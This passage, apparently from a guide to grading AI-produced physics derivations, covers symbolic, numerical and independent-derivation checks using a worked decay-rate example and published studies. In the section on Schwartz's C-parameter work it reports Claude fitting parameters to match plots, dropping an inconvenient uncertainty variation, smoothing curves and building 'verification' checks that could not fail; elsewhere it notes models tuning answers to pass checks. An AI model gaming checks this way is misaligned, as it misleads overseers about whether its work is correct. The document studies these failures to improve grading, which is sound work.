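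| factor 1/2 for identical particles missing | 0.00637 | passes | passes | passes |

With the wrong square root, the rate at threshold is 87% of μ²/(8πM) when it should be zero. Leaving out the square root gives a rate that does vanish at threshold, but quadrupling the leftover energy roughly quadruples the rate instead of doubling it. The last mistake, in step 9 of the 12-step derivation, changes 1/(100π) to 1/(50π) and passes every test, including the test of how the rate approaches zero.

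Dimensional analysis can't determine a pure number, and a limit tests only the parts of a result that survive in it. In example B, dimensions, the lowest order in μ and the behaviour near threshold strongly suggest that Γ is μ²√(1 − 4m²/M²)/M times a constant. All the remaining uncertainty is in the constant, which models and students most easily get wrong with identical particles, so the grader needs a check that depends on it.

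### Catching the missing factor of 1/2

The optical theorem provides a check on the decay rate. It follows from the requirement that probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of finding the decay products must rise by as much as the probability of finding the Φ particle falls. The theorem relates the decay rate Γ to a different amplitude, the one for Φ to remain Φ. At lowest order, Φ turns briefly into two φ particles, which then recombine. When M > 2m, the amplitude for this loop has an imaginary part, which equals MΓ by the theorem.

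To calculate it, the grader counts the ways to draw the loop. The interaction μΦφφ occurs twice, once where Φ splits and once where it re-forms. The two φ fields at the first point can join the two at the second in two ways, so the loop has a factor of 2μ². A standard integral supplies the rest, and the imaginary part is

2μ² · √(1 − 4m²/M²)/(16π).

With the usual numbers, this is 1/(10π). The correct rate gives MΓ = 10/(100π), which is the same. The flawed rate gives 10/(50π), which is twice as large, so the comparison reveals the mistake.

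However, the loop calculation can contain the same mistake. A solver might reason that each interaction contributes 2μ, multiply the two, and write 4μ² without noticing that this counts each loop twice. The imaginary part then doubles as well, so the two wrong results agree. Misreading the interaction as (μ/2)Φφφ also goes undetected, because it makes both the rate and the loop four times too small. The theorem is a good check on example B only if whoever calculates the loop counts the connections directly and checks the definition of μ in the question.

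A change of variables gives another check, and it needs no loop calculation. Suppose that Φ decays into two different particles, φ₁ and φ₂, with the same mass m, through an interaction gΦφ₁φ₂. The particles are distinguishable, so the rate has no factor of 1/2 for identical particles and equals g²√(1 − 4m²/M²)/(16πM). In terms of the fields a = (φ₁ + φ₂)/√2 and b = (φ₁ − φ₂)/√2, the interaction becomes (g/2)Φ(aa − bb), so Φ decays into two a particles or two b particles. Each decay has the same form as example B, with μ² = g²/4.

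Renaming the fields can't change Φ's lifetime. For g = 2, M = 10 and m = 3, the first description gives a decay rate of 1/(50π). The correct formula for example B gives 1/(100π) for each of the two decays, for the same total. The flawed formula gives a total of 1/(25π), so it fails. This check also detects a misread μ, which the optical theorem check did not. It would not detect a mistake that affects both descriptions equally, such as a wrong factor of π in the sum over directions.

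### When the model chooses the checks

A model that submitted the flawed lifetime could try to verify it by correctly stating that the rate has the right dimensions, is positive, vanishes at threshold, and doesn't depend on the sign of μ, but none of these checks could have revealed the mistake.

A model that presents a wrong result may have missed the error rather than hidden it. *When Verification Fails* (2026) reports that models verifying scientific claims tend to check the most prominent condition and overlook others, and suggests that they may accept their own wrong answers for the same reason. One proposed explanation is that the scientific text in their training data rarely contains claims that meet the most prominent condition but fail another.

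Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, provide the most direct evidence. They gave AI agents 17 programming tasks in mechanics, such as calculating how a plate bends, and let them run and test their code before submitting it. They then analysed 249 submissions that were wrong even though the agents had checked them. In 73% of these cases the tests did not cover enough of the task, in 70% the agent had relied on generic consistency checks, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the program. Some cases fell into more than one category. Because the analysis covers only failures, these percentages don't show how often self-checking works.

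Hamdi and colleagues also found that the model best at writing programs was not the best at testing them. When they asked models to write tests that accept a correct program and reject deliberately faulty ones, the best programmer succeeded 50% of the time and the best tester 83%. In an exploratory trial, they gave the programming and the testing to separate agents. The estimated chance that three attempts in a row would all be correct was then 89%, compared with at most 79% for any agent that tested its own work.

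Checks written for a specific problem can work better than generic ones. In the electron simulation, Qwen3-Max used a list of physical conditions designed for that task, which exposed a missing rescaling of the density. An uncentred-density test would not have detected this normalisation error, which is similar to the missing 1/2.

A model can also adjust its answer until it passes the checks. Yu studied this with 145 duality claims, each broken in one place, for example by deleting an interaction or changing a charge. Models had to repair the claims, and some could try again after each failure. Retrying raised the success rate by 8.3 percentage points for one model and 7.1 for another. But success meant passing the software's final checks, so the results don't show how many repaired claims are true. They also don't show how often the software misses an error, because Yu kept only broken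 claims that it had already caught.

Graders can adopt two precautions from the study. Its software rejected any answer that copied the first theory as its own dual, since a theory matches itself in every test. For 111 of the 145 claims, one of the final checks was stricter than the version used during the repairs, so the model could not tune its answer to the stricter check.

It helps to choose the checks before reading the model's own checks, and to hold at least one back if the model will get a chance to revise. It also helps to try each check on a result that is certainly wrong. Doubling the answer takes a few seconds, and if the doubled version still passes every check, none of them tests the normalisation.

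## Checking the algebra by computer

The checks so far mostly test the final formula, so they can show that a derivation is wrong without showing where. Computer algebra can test the intermediate steps. Programs such as Mathematica, Maple and SymPy (a free Python library) differentiate, integrate and solve equations exactly, and rarely lose a sign or a factor of two. A symbolic check uses such a program to recompute a step or a result.

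### The procedure

The grader divides the derivation into numbered steps and translates the inputs of each calculation into the language of a computer algebra program. The program computes the result, and the grader compares it with the corresponding line in the derivation. The grader lists any untranslated steps separately.

Here is the procedure applied to the flawed 12-step derivation of the lifetime in example B:

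| Step | What the program computes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the derivative of μΦφφ, once with respect to Φ and twice with respect to φ | 2μ, agrees |
| 3 | the square of 2μ | agrees |
| 7 | the positive solution p of (M/2)² = p² + m² | agrees |
| 10 | the integral of p/(16π²M) over all directions | agrees |
| 11 | the product of 1/(2M) and the results of steps 3 and 10 | agrees |
| 12 | 1/Γ | agrees |
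| 1, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | nothing | not checked |

All six calculations agree, but the lifetime is half what it should be. The mistake is in step 9, a sentence about counting identical particles that contains no algebra to recompute. The last row of the table is as important as the others because it lists the six statements a physicist still needs to read.

A program can sometimes check more than routine algebra, as in step 2. For a simple interaction like this one, it can find the magnitude of the amplitude by differentiating the interaction term once for each particle. If the grader copies the term from the question, the check also catches a misread convention, since (μ/2)Φφφ would give μ instead of 2μ.

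Checking the steps can expose bad reasoning behind a correct answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, describe a problem that asked for the central charge c, a number that characterises certain quantum field theories, as a function of a parameter λ. Claude Opus 4.6 derived an expression for c/2 equal to

λ² + (λ − 1)² − 2λ(λ − 1).

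This simplifies to 1, so c would be 2 for every λ. The model then cited "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)" and gave c = −12λ² + 12λ − 2, which is correct but does not follow from its algebra. Answer matching would pass this solution, but using a program to simplify one line would reveal the gap.

### Deciding whether two expressions are equal

The usual method is to subtract one expression from the other and simplify. If the result is zero, they are equal. If it isn't, either they differ or the program has missed an identity. For example, a solver might write the answer to example A as

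D = m²[K₂(mr) − K₀(mr)]/(8π²).

This equals mK₁(mr)/(4π²r), because K₂(z) − K₀(z) = 2K₁(z)/z. A program that doesn't apply this identity will leave a difference that looks nonzero.

Some kinds of expression have a canonical form, a standard way of writing them that is the same for all equal expressions. Polynomials are easy to compare because multiplying them out and sorting their terms gives a canonical form. But no such method works for all expressions. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether an expression is zero everywhere when expressions can be built from a variable, rational numbers, π, ln 2 and the exponential, sine and absolute value functions. The theorem applies to the class as a whole, so a program may still handle the particular formulas in a derivation without difficulty.

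Failed comparisons are common. Liu and colleagues tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, which they reworded to reduce the number of equivalent answers. SymPy confirmed only 68.0% of GPT-6.1-Sol's answers, but a language model that could see the reference solutions accepted 100%. The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash were 85.3% and 98.7%. Some of the unconfirmed answers used different conventions, and the language model may have accepted some wrong answers, but the two solvers' SymPy scores clearly depended on more than whether their physics was correct.

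Even well-established formulas can fail a computer check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference that experts have edited and proofread for years. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues, 2022) reports that an early attempt to check part of the library with Maple verified about 16% of formulas symbolically and 12% numerically. Most of the failures can't have been errors in the library, though the project did find one equation with a wrong sign. A failed comparison, like a disagreement with an answer key, is therefore a reason to recheck the derivation but doesn't prove that it is wrong.

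### Testing with random numbers

When simplification fails, the grader can put random numbers into both expressions and compare the results. For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits the chance of being misled. Suppose that two polynomials differ, and that their difference has total degree d. If the grader draws the value of each variable independently and at random from a set S containing |S| numbers, the chance that the difference comes out as zero is at most

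d/|S|.

For a nonzero polynomial of degree 20 and a million possible values for each variable, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the chance of getting zero at a random point by 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002. With one variable, this is because the polynomial has at most 20 roots. A second independent draw reduces the bound to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The lemma assumes exact arithmetic and values drawn after the solver has committed to an answer.

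Random substitution also works well for square roots, exponentials and Bessel functions, which the bound doesn't cover, because different formulas seldom agree at a random point. At m = 1.7 and r = 0.6, both forms of D above give 0.04176.

Rounding can still hide a difference. The number exp(π√163) is so close to a whole number that both round to the same value in ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits. *fieldsmith* tests difficult solutions at random fractions and keeps 30 digits.

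The test values should also cover the whole range in which the formula is supposed to hold. *HEPTABench* (2026), a set of particle physics tasks for AI agents, includes a relative of example B in which a particle of mass M decays into a fermion and its antiparticle, each of mass m. The correct rate is

Γ = (y²M/8π) · β³, with β = √(1 − 4m²/M²),

where y is the strength of the interaction. For y = 0.87, M = 1240 GeV and m = 320 GeV, the rate is 23.46 GeV. One wrong sign in the sum over the antiparticle's spins replaces β³ with β and gives 32.0 GeV, which is easy to spot. At m = 30 GeV, however, the two formulas differ by only 0.2%, so the wrong one would pass a test with a 1% tolerance.

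*HEPTABench* awards some marks for a numerical answer that is correct to within 1%, but the largest single share goes to formulas that match the reference at many pseudo-random masses and couplings. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) standardises signs and normalisations first, and also spreads its test values over the physically meaningful range.

### Domains and branches

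Some identities hold only for certain values. The square root of x² is x if x is positive, but for x = −3 it is 3. SymPy leaves √(x²) unchanged unless the user declares that x is positive or real. Declaring every symbol positive gives tidier output but makes SymPy accept √(x²) = x, and a random test that uses only positive numbers won't catch the error. The declaration is harmless if x is a mass. But if x is a position on a line, √(x²) is its distance from the origin, and replacing that with x makes the distance negative for every point to the left of the origin.

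Complex numbers cause similar trouble. The rule √a·√b = √(ab) fails for a = b = −1, where the left side is −1 and the right side is 1. The logarithm of a complex number has infinitely many values, which differ by multiples of 2πi. Software picks one by convention, and the chosen value jumps when the input crosses a line called a branch cut.

In the optical theorem check on example B, the decay rate comes from the imaginary part of an amplitude, whose sign depends on which side of the branch cut the amplitude is evaluated. The derivation may not state which side to use, and a program that picks the wrong one gets a negative rate. Even the reference library that Greiner-Petter and colleagues used omitted branch cuts from the data attached to its formulas.

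The grader should therefore give the program the allowed ranges listed when checking the question, and include negative or complex test values where those ranges permit them.

### The TPBench experiment

In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (June 2025), Gao, Li and colleagues measured how much symbolic checks help to pick out correct solutions. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt each problem in the harder levels of TPBench 50 times, then compared several ways of choosing one of the attempts.

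In the simplest method, the model graded its own solutions with repeated yes-or-no verdicts. A majority vote chose the most common answer. In the symbolic method, the same model, acting as a "verifier", split each distinct solution into steps, wrote and ran a SymPy script for every calculation, and compared the output with the solution. It then scored the whole solution 0 or 1. It repeated this process ten times per solution, and the solution with the highest average score was selected, with head-to-head comparisons to break ties.

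| How the answer was chosen | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, on average | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Model grading itself | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Majority vote | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| Step-by-step symbolic checks | 71.4% | 54.5% |
| Perfect selector | 85.7% | 63.6% |

A perfect selector finds a correct attempt whenever at least one of the 50 is correct. On level 5, the hardest, the symbolic method came close to that limit, and self-grading did no better than choosing at random. But level 5 has only 11 problems. The symbolic method solved six (54.5%), majority vote solved four, and a perfect selector would have solved seven. On level 4, majority vote solved one more problem than the symbolic method.

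Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models. On level 5, the symbolic method beat majority vote by one problem with OpenAI's o4-mini-high and tied with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On level 4, the two methods tied with o4-mini-high, and the symbolic method won by three problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Overall, the results favour symbolic checks, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

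It is also unclear how much of the gain came from SymPy. The verifier reread each solution step by step, while self-grading produced only a verdict on the whole solution. A fairer comparison would include a verifier that reads every step without SymPy.

Choosing among attempts is also a different task from judging a single derivation. On four of the 11 problems at level 5, none of the 50 attempts was correct, but the method still had to choose one. The study does not report how often the verifier accepts an incorrect attempt, which a grader of an open problem would need to know.

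### What the verifier checked and what it missed

The verifier split the average solution into about eight steps and wrote scripts for 83% of them. Gao and colleagues summarise what it could handle:

| Operation | Could the verifier check it? |
|---|---|
| Algebra with polynomials and fractions | yes |
| Standard derivatives and integrals | yes |
| Residues (used to evaluate complex integrals) | yes |
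| Approximations and limits | partly |
| General tensor manipulations, as in general relativity | no |
| Advanced path integrals, as in quantum field theory | no |

The verifier sometimes penalised correct steps that it could not check. Labelling such steps "unchecked" avoids this. Yu's software for duality claims, for example, has separate labels for checks with unknown outcomes, checks that do not apply, and checks that have not been implemented.

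Two solutions that Gao and colleagues print in full show the method's strengths and weaknesses. One comes from a problem about the distribution of dark matter. It needed the integral of X times a bell curve of standard deviation σ, from ν upwards, which is

σ · exp(−ν²/2σ²)/√(2π).

The solution had σ² in place of σ in one integral. SymPy recomputed the integral, and the verifier found this mistake and a similar one in another integral.

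The verifier also approved the last step of that solution, where the printed formula is wrong too. The step replaces erfc(−y) with 1 + erfc(y), but the correct replacement is 1 + erf(y), where erf is the error function and erfc(y) = 1 − erf(y). At y = 1, the correct value is 1.84 and the printed expression gives 1.16. The extra "c" may be only a misprint in the paper, but the verifier's script couldn't have caught it. The verifier had typed in the formula with erf, and the script simplified and printed that formula without comparing it with the solution.

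The other solution concerns particles created by the expansion of the universe. The size of the universe follows one formula before time zero and another after it. The solution put the earlier formula into an equation and solved for the time, getting a complex number with a positive real part. The algebra is correct, but the earlier formula does not apply at positive times. The verifier approved this step, though its "script" for checking the step contained only comments. It also approved the other seven of the first eight steps, then found a missing factor in step 9.

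The verdict of 0 was right, but the verifier did not detect a more serious problem than the missing factor, so correcting only that factor would still have left the derivation wrong. Gao and colleagues call the solution "not very close" to the expert's.

### Newer tools for tensors and quantum fields

Other software can perform some operations that SymPy could not. Tensors are arrays of quantities labelled by indices, and two equal tensor expressions can look different because their indices are named or ordered differently. *xCPS* (2026) describes how xAct, a set of Mathematica packages, rewrites such expressions in a canonical form so that a program can compare them directly. *SolutionsX* (2026) builds on xAct for theories of gravity that include fermions and adds a workflow for AI agents. *Alakazam* (2026) offers tensor algebra for field theory in the Julia language.

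*fieldsmith* avoids the problem of index names by writing out every component of a tensor and using ordinary algebra. This method is transparent, but the expressions quickly become long. The formula that defines a theory of the weak-force type, with the symmetry group SU(2), expands to 180 terms, and the corresponding formula for the strong force, with SU(3), expands to 1,650. The library also covers only classical fields, so it could check the field equation in example A but not the decay rate in example B.

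An early version of *fieldsmith* had a bug in the routine that tests whether a tensor is a combination of given building blocks. The routine solves a set of equations for the coefficients, but SymPy's solver silently ignored any equation that contained none of the unknowns. As a result, the routine accepted tensors with extra terms that should have ruled them out. The library now substitutes the solution back into every equation, and its tests include wrong claims that the routine must reject.

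For quantum calculations, a bigger difficulty is that the software can't detect input that makes no physical sense. Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Diagrammatica*, point out that a programming language rejects many kinds of invalid input, but a computer algebra system will process a formula that mixes two sign conventions without reporting an error. They estimate that a model has to make about 15 critical choices to write the code for a decay into two fermions. With an assumed error rate of 5% per choice, the whole calculation would be right only 46% of the time.

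Their solution is to stop the model from writing the algebra. The model fills in a short form with the particles, their spins and the type of interaction, and a fixed program does the rest with FeynCalc, a Mathematica package for particle physics. A physicist can check the form at a glance instead of checking pages of code. The exact calculations cover only processes with at most two outgoing particles and no loops. *SolutionsX* does not attempt loops either. Older packages such as FIRE help with loop integrals, but someone still has to set up the right integral.

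In *Solver Agent* (2026), a separate model checks the steps that the main model marks as pivotal. The checker receives only the step and the earlier results it depends on, and recomputes the step with its own tools. Hiding the rest of the work should make it harder for the checker to copy the main model's reasoning. Another process reviews the whole solution for missing steps and unsupported claims. But the main model chooses which steps get the closer check, and it may not pick the doubtful ones.

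### Correct algebra from a wrong starting point

A symbolic check tests whether one equation follows from another, so a derivation that starts from the wrong equation can pass every check. In one of Liu and colleagues' problems, GPT-5.6-Luna had to express how strongly a Feynman diagram diverges in terms of the numbers of its lines and interaction points. One end of a certain type of line attaches to each interaction point. An internal line has both ends attached and an external line has one, so I internal lines of this type, E external lines of this type and V interaction points satisfy 2I + E = V. The model wrote I + E = V. The rest of its algebra is correct, but the final formula is wrong because of this mistake. Counting the lines in a small diagram would have revealed it, since two points joined by a single line of this type have I = 1, E = 0 and V = 2.

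The same can happen with a formula that is correct elsewhere. To calculate a decay into a fermion and its antiparticle, Menzo and colleagues multiply the squared amplitude by p/(8πM²), which is right for those two particles because they are distinguishable. A grader who applied this formula unchanged to example B, with a squared amplitude of 4μ², would get (μ²/4πM)√(1 − 4m²/M²). The 12-step derivation has the same flawed result, so the computer would seem to confirm it.

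A formula may also have conditions that the algebra doesn't show. Lu and colleagues cite the first-order formula for the change in a system's lowest energy, which is reliable only if the disturbance is small compared with the gaps between energy levels. For a system with levels at 0 and 1 and a disturbance of strength λ that only mixes the two, the first-order change is zero for every λ, and computer algebra will confirm this. The true change is (1 − √(1 + 4λ²))/2, which is −0.01 for λ = 0.1 but −1.56 for λ = 2.

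If the person or model translating a derivation into a script shares the author's misunderstanding, the script will contain the same error and the results will agree, so the check will miss an error that the software could have caught. To reduce this risk, the translator should work from the question and the step's inputs without seeing the step's result, and the script should calculate that result instead of restating it. The grader can also introduce a deliberate error into the derivation, such as changing 4μ² to 2μ², and run the comparison again. If the program still reports agreement, it is not testing that line.

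## Simulation, experiment and a second derivation

A grader can test a derivation's starting point as well as its algebra by comparing the result with a simulation, a measurement or a second derivation.

### What makes a comparison informative

Suppose a program simulates the decays in example B and averages the lifetimes. With 100 decays, the statistical error is about 10%, small enough to tell the correct lifetime of 314 from the 157 of the flawed 12-step derivation. But the wrong spin sign that changed a decay rate by only 0.2% would take more than a million decays to detect reliably.

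Even a precise simulation can't reveal a mistake that it shares with the derivation. If the programmer takes the decay rate from the flawed derivation, the simulated lifetimes will average 157 and appear to confirm the derivation. To test for the missing factor of 1/2, the program has to start from the interaction μΦφφ and work out the possible final states itself.

The grader also has to fix the input values before making the comparison. If nobody has measured μ separately, the grader could choose whatever value makes the formula fit. The flawed formula, for example, gives a lifetime of 314 if μ is 0.71 instead of 1. Measuring the lifetime for other values of m wouldn't expose the mistake, because both formulas depend on m in the same way. The grader would need a value of μ from a different process, such as the scattering of two φ particles.

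### Schwartz's calculation with Claude

The C-parameter describes how the particles from an electron-positron collision spread out. It is 0 if they all travel along one line and 1 if they spread evenly in every direction. Three massless particles can't exceed C = 3/4, so the simplest calculation predicts no events above that value. The next order of the calculation includes a fourth particle and predicts events there, but the prediction grows without limit close to 3/4. Physicists remove this false spike by resummation, which adds up the largest terms from every order.

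*Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026) presents a resummation that Claude Opus 4.5 carried out under the supervision of Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz. Schwartz communicated only through text prompts and chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

The main numerical test uses EVENT2, an older program that simulates these collisions at the next order. The derivation predicts the coefficients of ln²c and ln c in the distribution just above 3/4, where c = (8/3)(C − 3/4). The test subtracts these predicted terms from the simulated distribution. The remainder should level off as c approaches zero, and would keep growing if a coefficient were wrong. It levelled off in each of the calculation's three parts, and the coefficients also match an earlier result by Catani and Webber. The level, 144 ± 3, came from the simulation,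 so it doesn't test the theory. EVENT2 also can't test what the formula predicts beyond the next order.

Schwartz's account, *vibe physics*, describes what went wrong. Claude had trouble with the simulation's normalisation, including factors of 2 and histogram binning, but after a few tries its theory curve matched the simulated data. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. When he later asked for a plot with an uncertainty band, Claude dropped one of the three standard variations because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it look smoother.

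Some of Claude's checks could not have failed. One program used an oversimplified formula that automatically reproduced the known result when one factor was set to 1. A "verification" document contained coefficients that were not in the paper; Claude had constructed them to satisfy a consistency condition.

The most serious mistake was in the central formula, which Claude had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed it at first and needed hours to confirm it. He also had to tell Claude which standard cross-checks to run. Each took Claude about five minutes and revealed bugs. The final plot looks similar to the faked one, so a reader could not have told from the plots which was correct.

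Two of the paper's formulas for the predicted logarithms differ by a factor of 4/3 because one includes the constant C_F twice. This is probably a slip in notation, since a real error of that size would have spoiled the comparison with EVENT2.

A finished plot is weak evidence, so a grader should ask for the raw simulation output and the script, rerun the comparison, and list every number that came from a fit.

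### Comparing a formula with direct numerical integration

A proposed answer to an open problem can sometimes be checked numerically. In *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026) used Gemini Deep Think to find a formula for an integral I(N, α). The integral determines how much power a loop of cosmic string, a hypothetical thin strand of energy, radiates as gravitational waves. N labels the frequency, and the angle α describes the shape of the loop. Earlier attempts had produced only partial or approximate formulas, but a computer can evaluate the integral for particular values of N and α, and a proposed formula can be checked against the results.

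The system wrote each candidate formula as a Python function, and software compared the function with the numerical integral at random parameter values. The system explored about 600 candidates and discarded more than 80%. This comparison is informative because numerical integration uses none of the derivation's steps and the formula has no adjustable constants.

However, the software tests the Python function, which may differ from the written derivation. The search produced six methods, and the written version of one lacked a factor of 4j + 1 in a denominator. A larger model found the mistake later when a researcher asked it to verify the proofs. Brenner and colleagues don't explain why the numerical test didn't catch the error. The code may have been right and the written formula wrong.

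The paper still contains another slip, in the derivation of an approximate formula for large N. One line adds a term with the prefactor 2π/sin²(α/2) to a term with the prefactor 2π/cos²(α/2). The next line should equal this sum, but at α = 90° it is half as large. The next line is correct, and both prefactors should contain π instead of 2π. The final formula therefore passes its numerical test despite the error. Evaluating each line at a single angle would have revealed it.

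The numerical comparison also showed that an early version of the approximate formula was incomplete. Its leading part, proportional to γ + ln(πN) with γ ≈ 0.577, did not match the numerical results well enough, so the researchers asked for the next term. At α = 60° that term is −0.42, compared with a leading part of 4.0 at N = 10 and 8.6 at N = 1,000. Leaving it out causes an error of about 5% even at N = 1,000, so a test with a 10% tolerance could have missed the omission.

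All these tests take the integral as given. If its derivation from the theory of gravity contained a mistake, all six methods and the numerical integration would share it.

### Results that already had support

*A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* (Parisi and Zamponi, 2026) proves a relation that the two already had strong reasons to believe. Jamming is the transition at which a dense packing of spheres becomes rigid. A theory from 2014, exact for spheres in infinitely many dimensions, describes the transition with three exponents. Two of them, a = 0.29213 and b = 0.70787, added up to 1 to every digit anyone had calculated, but nobody could prove that the sum was exactly 1.

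A separate argument also supported the relation. Wyart and collaborators had studied when the network of contacts between spheres is only just stable, and predicted that α = 1/(2 + θ), where α describes how common small gaps between spheres are and θ describes how rare weak forces are. The theory's values, α = 0.41269 and θ = 0.42311, satisfy this prediction to five digits.

Parisi and Zamponi first had Claude study the equations numerically and write a program to verify the relation with high precision. They asked for a proof only at the end of the 40-prompt conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 found one with minimal supervision. The physicists checked it, pointed out inconsistencies in an early version, and removed some obscure, unnecessary parts.

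The numerical evidence supports the conclusion but not the argument, so it is more informative to test the intermediate steps. The central step of this proof is the identity

c(D − 2N) = (1 − a − b)K,

where c is the third exponent and D, N and K are integrals that a computer can evaluate. At the physical value of c, both sides are zero, so even an identity with a wrong coefficient would appear to hold. But the proof derives the identity for any c between 0 and 1. At other values the two sides are generally not zero, and a grader who evaluated them there would have a real test.

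The proof also assumes several things, including that the solution the theory describes exists. Numerical work supports these assumptions, but the paper doesn't prove them.

Gluons carry the strong force, and each has a helicity of plus or minus. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at the simplest level of calculation, the amplitude for a process with exactly one minus gluon can be nonzero for certain special momenta. Physicists had often presumed that it was zero. A recursion equivalent to summing Feynman diagrams gives the amplitudes for three to six gluons, and the six-gluon amplitude has 32 terms. In one region of momenta, these amplitudes simplify to short products. GPT-5.2 Pro used the pattern in those products to guess a formula for any number of gluons, which an internal OpenAI model then proved.

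Because the guess came from the first few amplitudes, its agreement with them is not evidence that it holds for larger numbers of gluons. Guevara and colleagues checked the general formula by hand with the recursion. The proof uses the same recursion, so a mistake in the recursion could affect both. They also tested the formula against identities that every such amplitude must satisfy, including Weinberg's soft theorem, which describes what happens as one gluon's energy approaches zero. These tests are better evidence because they don't depend on the recursion.

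A grader can try a small case, but has to choose the test values carefully. For four gluons, the general expression and the short one are

½(s₂₃s₄₁ + s₁₂s₃₄) and ¼(s₁₂ + s₂₃)(s₃₄ + s₄₁),

where each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta. If s₁₂ and s₃₄ are +1 and the other two are −1, the first expression gives 1 and the second gives 0. The short formula is still correct, because no momenta in its region produce that combination. The grader has to choose momenta from the region and calculate the signs from them.

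### Deriving the result again

A second derivation is most useful if it takes a different route. For example B, a solver can put the particles in a large box of volume V and count the states into which Φ can decay. Each state contains one φ particle with momentum p and one with momentum −p. Fermi's golden rule, a standard result of quantum mechanics, gives the decay rate as

Γ = 2πh²ρ,

where h is the strength of the coupling between Φ and one of these states, and ρ is the number of states per unit of energy.

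In this problem, h² = 2μ²/(M³V). To find ρ, the solver lists the possible momenta and pairs each with its opposite. The pair (p, −p) is the same state as (−p, p), so there are half as many states as momenta. This gives ρ = VpM/(16π²), where p is now the size of the momentum. The volume cancels, leaving

Γ = μ²p/(4πM²).

With μ = 1, M = 10 and m = 3, p is 4 and the rate is 1/(100π), which is correct. The factor of 1/2 that the 12-step derivation left out comes from listing the states, which makes it harder to overlook. A misread μ would still affect both derivations equally, as with the optical theorem.

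Models tend to repeat a method that works, so a grader may need to forbid it explicitly. Brenner and colleagues obtained several of their six methods by describing the successful method in a new prompt and telling Gemini not to use it. Four of the six still use the same formula to combine the coefficients of a series, so agreement among those four would not test that formula.

### When two models make the same mistake

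A second model can derive a result quickly, but its agreement is worth less if it tends to fail on the same problems as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are both wrong:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. In tests of 15 models on true-or-false claims, the correlation between text answers was about 0.25. If two models with that correlation are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 3.25% of problems, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

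Two wrong derivations agree only if they reach the same wrong result. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A derivation can go wrong in many more ways, but some mistakes, such as a missing factor of two, are much more likely than others.

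The table shows how much this could matter. None of these studies measured the chance of a match for physics derivations, so the 10% is an assumption and the 60% comes from multiple-choice questions.

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | Chance that two wrong results match | Both wrong | Share of matching results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 60% | 3.25% | 2.3% |
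| 40% | 0 | 10% | 16% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 60% | 22% | 24% |

In the last row, both models are right on 42% of problems and reach the same wrong result on 13.2%, so about a quarter of their matching results are wrong. Agreement between two models is strong evidence that a result is correct on problems both usually solve, but much weaker on problems near the limit of their ability.

Choosing a second model from a different company helps less than one might expect. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activations, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36 by one method), but the share of false claims that both models accepted changed by less than one percentage point. The second model's accuracy matters more. In the example with two 10% error rates, if the second model were instead wrong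 20% of the time, both models would be wrong on 3.8% of problems even if the correlation between their errors were only 0.15. That is worse than before. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even when they come from different companies.

Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Majority voting did help on TPBench, where the answers came from many attempts by one model.

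Repeating the derivation with the same model is an even weaker check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions.

Schwartz used Claude, GPT and Gemini, which caught errors in each other's work. GPT also solved an integral that Claude had set up wrongly. Schwartz considered agreement among all three a good sign, but still found a few places where they had all missed terms. None of them could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, which left a stray log(4π) in the result.

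The second solver should receive the question and its conventions but not the first derivation. If the results agree, the grader should still look for steps that both derivations took from the same source or textbook formula.

### When the check is wrong

A numerical check can reject a correct result. Example A starts from an integral over all momenta, so a grader might test the answer by evaluating that integral numerically up to some large momentum P. At m = r = 1 the correct value is D = 0.01525, but stopping at P = 100 gives −0.0066 and stopping at P = 1,000 gives 0.0010. Increasing P further does not help, because the result keeps oscillating. Multiplying the integrand by exp(−εp) and reducing ε toward zero brings the result steadily closer to 0.01525.

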